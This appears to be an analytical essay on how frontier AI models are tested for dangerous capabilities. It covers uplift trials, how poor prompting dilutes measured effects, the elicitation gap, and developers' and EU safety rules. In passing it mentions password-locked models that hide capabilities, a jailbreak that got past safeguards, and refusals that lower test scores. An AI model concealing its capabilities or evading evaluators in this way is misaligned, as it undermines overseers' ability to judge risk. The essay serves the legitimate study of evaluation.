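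Models also go out of date during a trial. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's organisers. Participants got GPT-5 as soon as OpenAI released it, but by then more than two-thirds of the trial was over. The delay doesn't bias the estimate for the models people used, but it becomes a problem when a developer cites the result to clear a newer model.

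### A doubling that looks like 1.3

A trial's main result is an average over everyone in a group, including people who used the model badly. Suppose the model doubles the chance of success for the 30% of participants who use it well and does nothing for the other 70%. If everyone would have had the same chance without it, the trial finds a ratio of

$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.3.$$

More generally, if a share $q$ of participants use the model well and it multiplies their success by $r$, the observed ratio and the ratio for good users are

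$$RR = 1 + q(r-1), \qquad r = 1 + \frac{RR - 1}{q}.$$

The table applies the second formula to the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, for three invented values of $q$.

| Share who use the model well | Ratio for those people | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.6 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 0.13 to 6.4 |

Dividing by $q$ raises the estimate and widens the interval. If the original interval includes 1, meaning no effect, the corrected one does too. The formula also assumes that people who prompt well are no better than others at the task without the model. If the 30% who prompt well would have produced 60% of the successes without the model, the trial's ratio is 1.6 instead of 1.3.

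Whether 1.3 or 2 is the right figure depends on the threshold. The average of 1.3 fits if the people who attempt misuse are a random sample of novices, but the ratio of 2 is closer if they would practise for months or find a partner who had.

### Patients who skip their pills

Drug trials have a similar problem with patients who don't take the drug. Statisticians first compare the groups as assigned, which gives the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the drug. To estimate the effect on those who took it because of the trial, they divide by the difference in uptake:

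$$\text{effect on compliers} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{c_1 - c_0},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that took the drug. In the dilution example, a baseline of 20% gives success rates of 26% and 20%. If 30% of the treatment group took the drug and nobody in the control group did, the effect on compliers is $6/0.3 = 20$ points, which recovers the doubling from 20% to 40%.

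The formula also corrects for controls who get the drug elsewhere. If 10% of the control group took it with the same benefit, its success rate would be 22%, and $4/0.2$ again gives 20 points. Without the correction, the ratio would fall from 1.3 to about 1.2. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that control groups can be exposed to AI built into search engines and that participants may use commercial models after hours. Another trial of AI help, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), treats its main estimates as conservative for this reason. In the laboratory trial, only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI for study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

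AI researchers already use the correction outside misuse testing. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, between 28% and 38% of the participants who had access to AI help never used it for proposals, and the paper reports estimates with and without the adjustment. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for customer service agents at Alibaba. The method needs random assignment to change how many people use the tool, and to affect results only through that use. Researchers can check the first condition in their data, but usually have to argue for the second. For example, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), a trial of recommendations for supplying medicines, reports a first-stage estimate showing that assignment strongly predicted compliance, and calls the second condition highly plausible.

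In a misuse trial, however, poor use is usually a bigger problem than non-use. The treatment group in the laboratory averaged 23 prompts a day, so nearly everyone complied by any ordinary definition, and dividing the measured effect by a compliance rate close to 1 barely changes it. Poor use is more like a patient taking a pill at the wrong time and in the wrong dose. To correct for it, researchers would have to define good use and measure it without looking at who succeeded. They would also have to assume that poor use has no effect, although bad advice can set a novice back. Even whether people used the AI at all can be hard to measure. Compliance rates are uncertain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a trial of AI policies for reviewers at a machine-learning conference.

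Hong and colleagues also did a separate analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with models completed the cell-culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Dropping people after randomisation can distort a comparison if the model affects who gives up, but this analysis excluded similar numbers from each group (13 and 12). It corrects for missed sessions but not for poor prompting.

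### Too few people, or the wrong average

Low statistical power and bias can both produce a disappointing result, but they need different remedies. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group to complete the core sequence, which turned out to be much harder than they expected. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

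More participants would fix low power but not dilution, which is a bias. Extra tasks likewise don't fix an under-elicited benchmark. If the true ratio is 2 for good users and 1.3 on average, and the baseline is 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group that observes exactly the average has an interval from about 0.78 to 2.2. With 5,000 in each group, the interval runs from about 1.21 to 1.40. Only the larger trial rules out a doubling, even though the model doubles success for nearly a third of the participants.

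Dilution also reduces statistical power. With a one-sided 5% test, a trial needs about 62 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. It needs about 600 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 26%.

A developer that treats a non-significant difference as a pass can mistake either problem for safety. Amazon's rule risks this error because it does not count a non-significant gain as material, and each domain had only about 45 people per group. The rule that a model passes only if the upper limit is below the threshold instead requires the developer to show that the effect is small enough. Under that rule, the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial is evidence against a threefold effect on a typical task, but not against a doubling.

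Some researchers doubt that small trials should test hypotheses at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten participants, argues for describing how different people work with AI and where they fail. It identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure. Such observations can reveal a removable obstacle that an average would hide, but they cannot show how much uplift removing it would produce.

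### How a trial can exceed real misuse

The trial by Hong and colleagues was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, supplies, hourly pay and a completion bonus, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They didn't have to combine the tasks into a working whole, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

Such help raises the success rate, but its effect on uplift depends on which obstacles it removes. Suppose the trial leaves out a stage of a real attempt that only one person in ten gets through, with or without the model. Trial success rates of 20% without the model and 40% with it become 2% and 4% in a real attempt. The ratio is still 2, but the difference falls from 20 points to 2. If the model makes people 1.5 times as likely to get through that stage, the real rates are 2% and 6%, so the trial understates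 the ratio but still overstates the difference.

The effects of supervision and pay are harder to judge. Staff watching for accidents may prevent mistakes that would end an unsupervised attempt, while a rule against outside help stops participants from asking a friend, as a real novice might. Participants in the laboratory trial could read online forums but not post questions on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can change performance dramatically. Paid participants keep coming after a casual attacker would have lost interest, but they have less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm. Most participants who answered the written questions for Zhang and colleagues were paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers.

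Amazon's design has a clearer upward error. One group revised its plans with the model on a second day, but no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement from the extra day's thought counts as uplift. Amazon's requirement that new plans also improve limits the effect of this error, but the estimate for revised plans is probably too high.

METR's post says that nobody yet knows whether trials over- or underestimate real effects, but the evidence is stronger for some errors than for others. The comparison with models working alone and the reanalysis of the transcripts both show that participants failed to use available help. The supplied laboratory mainly inflates the absolute chance of success. A trial like this one therefore probably understates the uplift ratio that practised users would get from the same models and overstates the chance that any of them would succeed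 outside the trial.

### A trial that could settle it

To find out how much inexperience with models matters, researchers would have to assign experience at random. In a two-by-two trial, half of the participants would get four hours of training in using models and half would get several weeks, on harmless, unrelated technical problems. Researchers would then randomly assign participants within each half to do the real tasks with a model or with only the internet. The internet-only groups need the same training because weeks of technical practice may help people even without a model. If long training raises the uplift substantially, trials with untrained novices have been understating it.

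The number of participants needed depends heavily on the endpoint. Suppose long training raises the share of good users from 30% to 80%, and the model doubles good users' success rate. If 20% of people succeed without the model, 36% of the trained group and 26% of the untrained group would succeed with it. A trial would need about 460 people in each of the four groups, or 1,840 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two uplifts. With an endpoint that 40% reach unaided, the rates become 72% and 52%, and about 580 people in all are enough. A trial of 580 would be close to the size of Amazon's planning exercise, but nearly four times the size of the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million. METR's post describes most of those costs as fixed and calls skilled staff the scarcer resource.

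Researchers would also need to record progress at several dates to see whether the gap between groups grows or closes. The core sequence would be a poor primary endpoint, since 93% of the control group never completed it. A graded measure of the steps completed would give more information, provided the researchers chose it in advance and checked that reaching a late step predicts finishing.

One such trial would still cover only the models its participants used. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests, or recruiting new participants continuously as new models arrive. It limits the idea to releases that a developer can reverse, because people would be using each model before its trial had finished. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, lists standard task libraries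 and versioned infrastructure among the emerging solutions. With the same tasks and a preserved version of the old model, a later trial could compare old and new models directly, so researchers would not have to guess how much of any change came from the participants.

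## What should follow when the gap is unknown?

A developer usually has to decide about release long before anyone could measure the elicitation gap with a trial or a retest. Without a good estimate, it can decline to classify the model as below the threshold and apply the stricter safeguards. It can require the score to fall below the threshold by a set allowance. Or it can accept the score, publish the test conditions and let others judge. For the model that solved 38 of 100 tasks, the first option leads to the stricter safeguards, and so does the second if the allowance is larger than 2.5 points. The third leads to an ordinary release.

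### What the rules ask of testers

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls.

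The Code (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) commits its signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario and give the model tools like those it will have in use. Evaluation teams must have enough time and compute, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The only number in these requirements is 20 business days, which the Code offers as an appropriate minimum time for most risks and test methods. A regulator can check whether a developer allowed 20 days, but it can check the match with misuse actors only if the developer has said who they are and what resources they have.

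An unknown gap must also add to the uncertainty in the verdict. Signatories to the Code apply a safety margin that allows for "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other uncertainties. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but developers must report it to the Commission's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would fail. Reporting a tipping point would be a natural way to describe those conditions. A developer that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator must also count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.

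One exemption could reintroduce under-elicitation. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. But newer models often gain more from large budgets, so the two could score equally on a lightweight benchmark run with a small budget even if the newer one is much more capable in practice. The Code calls for a wide margin here too, again without giving a figure.

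Anthropic's rules have become less specific over time. Its 2023 policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, which was easy to check, although a team could use it on methods that don't work. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a duty to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally what further research would add, explaining that specific methods go out of date. The July 2026 version drops the comparison with adversaries. In it, Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability tests, and to share what it finds.

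The verdict also has weaker consequences than before. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the 2026 policy, the firm commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. In their place, Anthropic is to publish a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if the model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

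OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares its tests with what the adversary in its threat model could extract, but it doesn't specify how much effort testers should put into elicitation. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promised to use suitable scaffolding so that tests would reflect the systems others were likely to build with a model.

| Rule | Required effort | Comparison with likely users | Allowance for the gap |
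|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | State of the art; 20 business days usually appropriate | Match relevant misusers and expected use | Safety margin, no size |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | None in the passage it later replaced | Sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | None stated | Match adversaries' expected efforts | Informal estimates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" | None stated | None stated |
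| OpenAI, April 2025 | None stated | Approximate the adversary in the threat model | Uncertainty considered, no figure |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Appropriate scaffolding | Systems that others are likely to build | Buffer, no size |

None of these rules would let an outsider calculate whether 38 out of 100 is a pass. The comparison with misusers comes closest, because a developer could turn it into a token budget, a set of tools and a number of attempts. A concrete standard of effort might include the steps on the checklist that AI Security Institute researchers follow, which covers fixing egregious failures, giving the model appropriate tools, and exhausting the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. But the institute regards the norms for the more creative parts of elicitation as still changing, which suggests careless testing is easier to catch with a checklist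 than unimaginative testing.

The rules also leave out some of the people who create the gap. Someone who builds a powerful scaffold around a released model may have no duty to test the combination. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidance treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so it doesn't meet this threshold.

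### Decisions made under doubt

When unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold, OpenAI has several times treated it as if it had. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. A precautionary designation brings the same safeguards as a confirmed one, so OpenAI took on the burden of those safeguards without having shown that either model had reached the threshold.

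OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the Critical level in August 2026, when it said it could not rule that level out for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. Expert-led tests confirmed the capability less than a month later, so the precaution was right. This one case is weak evidence about others, since it is much easier to confirm that a model can build an exploit than that it can help a novice make a pathogen.

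"Cannot rule out" is also an incomplete rule unless the developer states what would rule the capability out. If any doubt were enough, every capable model would be classified as High, so the developer has to say how serious the doubt must be.

Verdicts that a model is below a threshold have rested on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic relied partly on subjective judgement when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold, and METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. A trend is reasonable evidence when the model is far below the threshold, but it includes any elicitation gap that the earlier measurements shared.

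In 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. To support this, it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was the less capable of the two. That doesn't show Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because if Opus 4 was well above it, both could have been.

Governments have also acted on an unmeasured capability. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. It said the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers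 had tested the safeguards. Nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, so customers went without the models while the question was investigated.

### Do the published reports support the verdicts?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and nearly saturated the fourth. OpenAI called its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices but did not explain why o3 was still below the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores or say what score would have changed its verdict.

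Some of his examples show how much elicitation can matter. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, which differs from Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times as much as Anthropic's two scores differ from each other. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the difference may come from the set-up or scoring method. Google DeepMind's case is clearer because one company scored the same test twice. Its result on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one.

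Stein-Perlman acknowledges that he picked these examples by hand because the public information was too limited for a systematic check. They show that large gaps occur but not how often. He also doubts that better tests would change much, since he expects companies' results to have little effect on their safeguards.

The replies to his post don't settle the dispute. One commenter finds Anthropic's high thresholds fairly defensible because current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little use in a real project. On this view, under-elicitation also matters less. The commenter may be right that high scores overstate practical help, but such poor tests couldn't show that a model is below a threshold either. This commenter, too, couldn't see why Anthropic had judged one Claude 4 model dangerous and the other not. Another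 commenter claims to have found unknown software flaws with Sonnet 4 and blames weaker results on the testers' lack of skill. A third asks who decides what counts as a good test, a fair question about any rule that requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation.

Published test results can also leave readers unable to tell how far refusals lowered a model's scores. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that developers rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Meta's single published sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1 reported no meaningful uplift but did not make clear which version had been tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused.

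Reporting seems to have become somewhat more detailed since, at least at some companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about one model each, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, with the Code's elicitation requirement. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and biology results that count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. Each removes a common cause of low scores, although reporting a technique doesn't show that the testers applied it well.

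### Publishing the score as a lower bound

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that people who build on a model know what its developer did and did not test. This should take little extra work. The developer of the example model would report that it solves at least 38% of the tasks, apart from sampling error and false successes, with a given scaffold, 2.5 million tokens and one attempt per task. An outsider with a better scaffold could then start from the same conditions and report a higher bound.

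Test conditions matter because they can greatly change a model's score. Riegler and colleagues report that one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of a benchmark's 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. A score of 38% reported without its test conditions could lie anywhere from the bottom to the top of a similarly wide range.

A lower bound alone cannot support a verdict that a model is below a threshold. A developer who adopts the proposal and still judges the model below the threshold is also claiming that the rest of the gap is small, and needs separate evidence for that claim. Riegler and colleagues write that restricting access is a rational hedge if a developer cannot bound what others will elicit. They also want developers to keep monitoring the models they serve, to do the elicitation testing before release when the weights will be public, and to give independent testers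 the resources to try what the developer could not.

Full disclosure also has a drawback, because attackers could use a list of untested techniques to decide where to start. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers publish at least whether the model crossed each threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to a government body. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office similarly receives a description of how the developer elicited the model, and at least five randomly chosen samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But a requirement to use state-of-the-art methods is weak unless someone at the office knows those methods well enough to judge what developers submit. The experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier research, and said the AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

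### What an allowance does to the test

A larger allowance makes a pass more trustworthy and a failure less informative. Of the two models in the section on margins, one has an accessible capability of 53%, which the test under-elicits by 15 points, and the other has 30%, which the test measures correctly. Suppose a developer has one of these models, considers the two equally likely, and uses the same 100-task test and 50% threshold.

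| Allowance | Chance that the model passes | If it passes, chance it is over the threshold | If it fails, chance it is over the threshold | Cost ratio up to which a pass justifies release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 41% | 97% | 1.4 |
| 8 points | 42% | 15% | 75% | 5.5 |
| 15 points | 12% | 4% | 56% | 25 |
| 19.5 points | 3% | 1% | 51% | about 70 |

With no allowance, a pass is weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 41%. With an allowance of 19.5 points, a pass is strong evidence but almost never happens. The developer learns almost nothing from a failure, which raises the probability only from 50% to 51%.

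The last column depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is over the threshold, and $R$ the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of needless safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth applying when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

If a false pass is 10 times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, the developer should apply safeguards whenever $p$ is above about 9%. If it is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%, and $p$ stays above that even after a pass with the largest allowance in the table. A developer who accepts that ratio and starts from even odds should therefore apply the safeguards without waiting for this test. The test is more useful for clearly weaker models. A model that solves 10 of 100 tasks, for example, would pass under every allowance in the table.

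The ratio differs between thresholds. Safeguards at High often mean filters and monitoring on a product the company runs itself, at moderate cost if it has already built them for another model. A Critical designation can halt development, so a needless one is far more expensive. A false pass is also worse at Critical, and worst when the developer publishes the weights.

A company has reason to underestimate the ratio, because it loses users and time when safeguards are needless, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a false pass. This is a reason to have someone else set the ratio, or at least to make the company state it before the test. Fixing it in advance would also meet Stein-Perlman's request that companies say what result would change their minds.

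A developer can release a model in stages while the gap is unknown. The EU's Code lists staged access among its example safeguards, with vetted users first and wider release as monitoring results come in. It also commits signatories to give independent evaluators access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. If the model stays on the developer's servers, these measures limit the harm in the meantime and produce some of the evidence that would reveal the gap.

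### Evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about costs and values, which no test can resolve. The rest is about how large gaps usually are and how often precautions turn out to be needless, and developers could collect evidence on both.

A first step could be to follow up every decision, including the passes. Suppose that ten models receive a precautionary designation, and strong retests a year later confirm two of them. The other eight designations were needless, so the precautions were justified if a false pass is more than four times as bad as a needless designation. If the retests confirm eight, a false pass need only be more than a quarter as bad. Retesting only the designated models would miss the false passes, which an allowance is supposed to prevent. The follow-up team would first have to show that it can elicit the hidden capabilities of password-locked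 models.

Two teams working separately could estimate what both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking some, returning them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the 62 tasks that the example model failed, if one team finds a way to make it solve $n_1$ of them, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ tasks appear on both lists, the estimated number within reach is

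$$\hat b = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If the teams solve 12 and 10 tasks, with 8 in common, the estimate is 15 reachable tasks, of which they have already found 14. The model's accessible capability would be about 53%. With only 4 in common, the estimate is 30, of which they have found 18, and accessible capability would be about 68%. A small overlap therefore suggests that many reachable tasks remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all reachable tasks are equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and solve the easiest tasks first, so the overlap will usually be too large and the estimate too low. The method also cannot count tasks that need a technique neither team could have tried.

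Anthropic has set a comparable goal for its safeguards. It plans to improve its internal red team until the team finds more potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report them. A developer could apply the same test to elicitation by paying outsiders for each task the model had failed that they can get it to solve with the stated users' resources. The developer would have grounds for a larger allowance if outsiders regularly beat the internal team, and could defend a smaller one if they rarely did so despite good prizes and adequate access.
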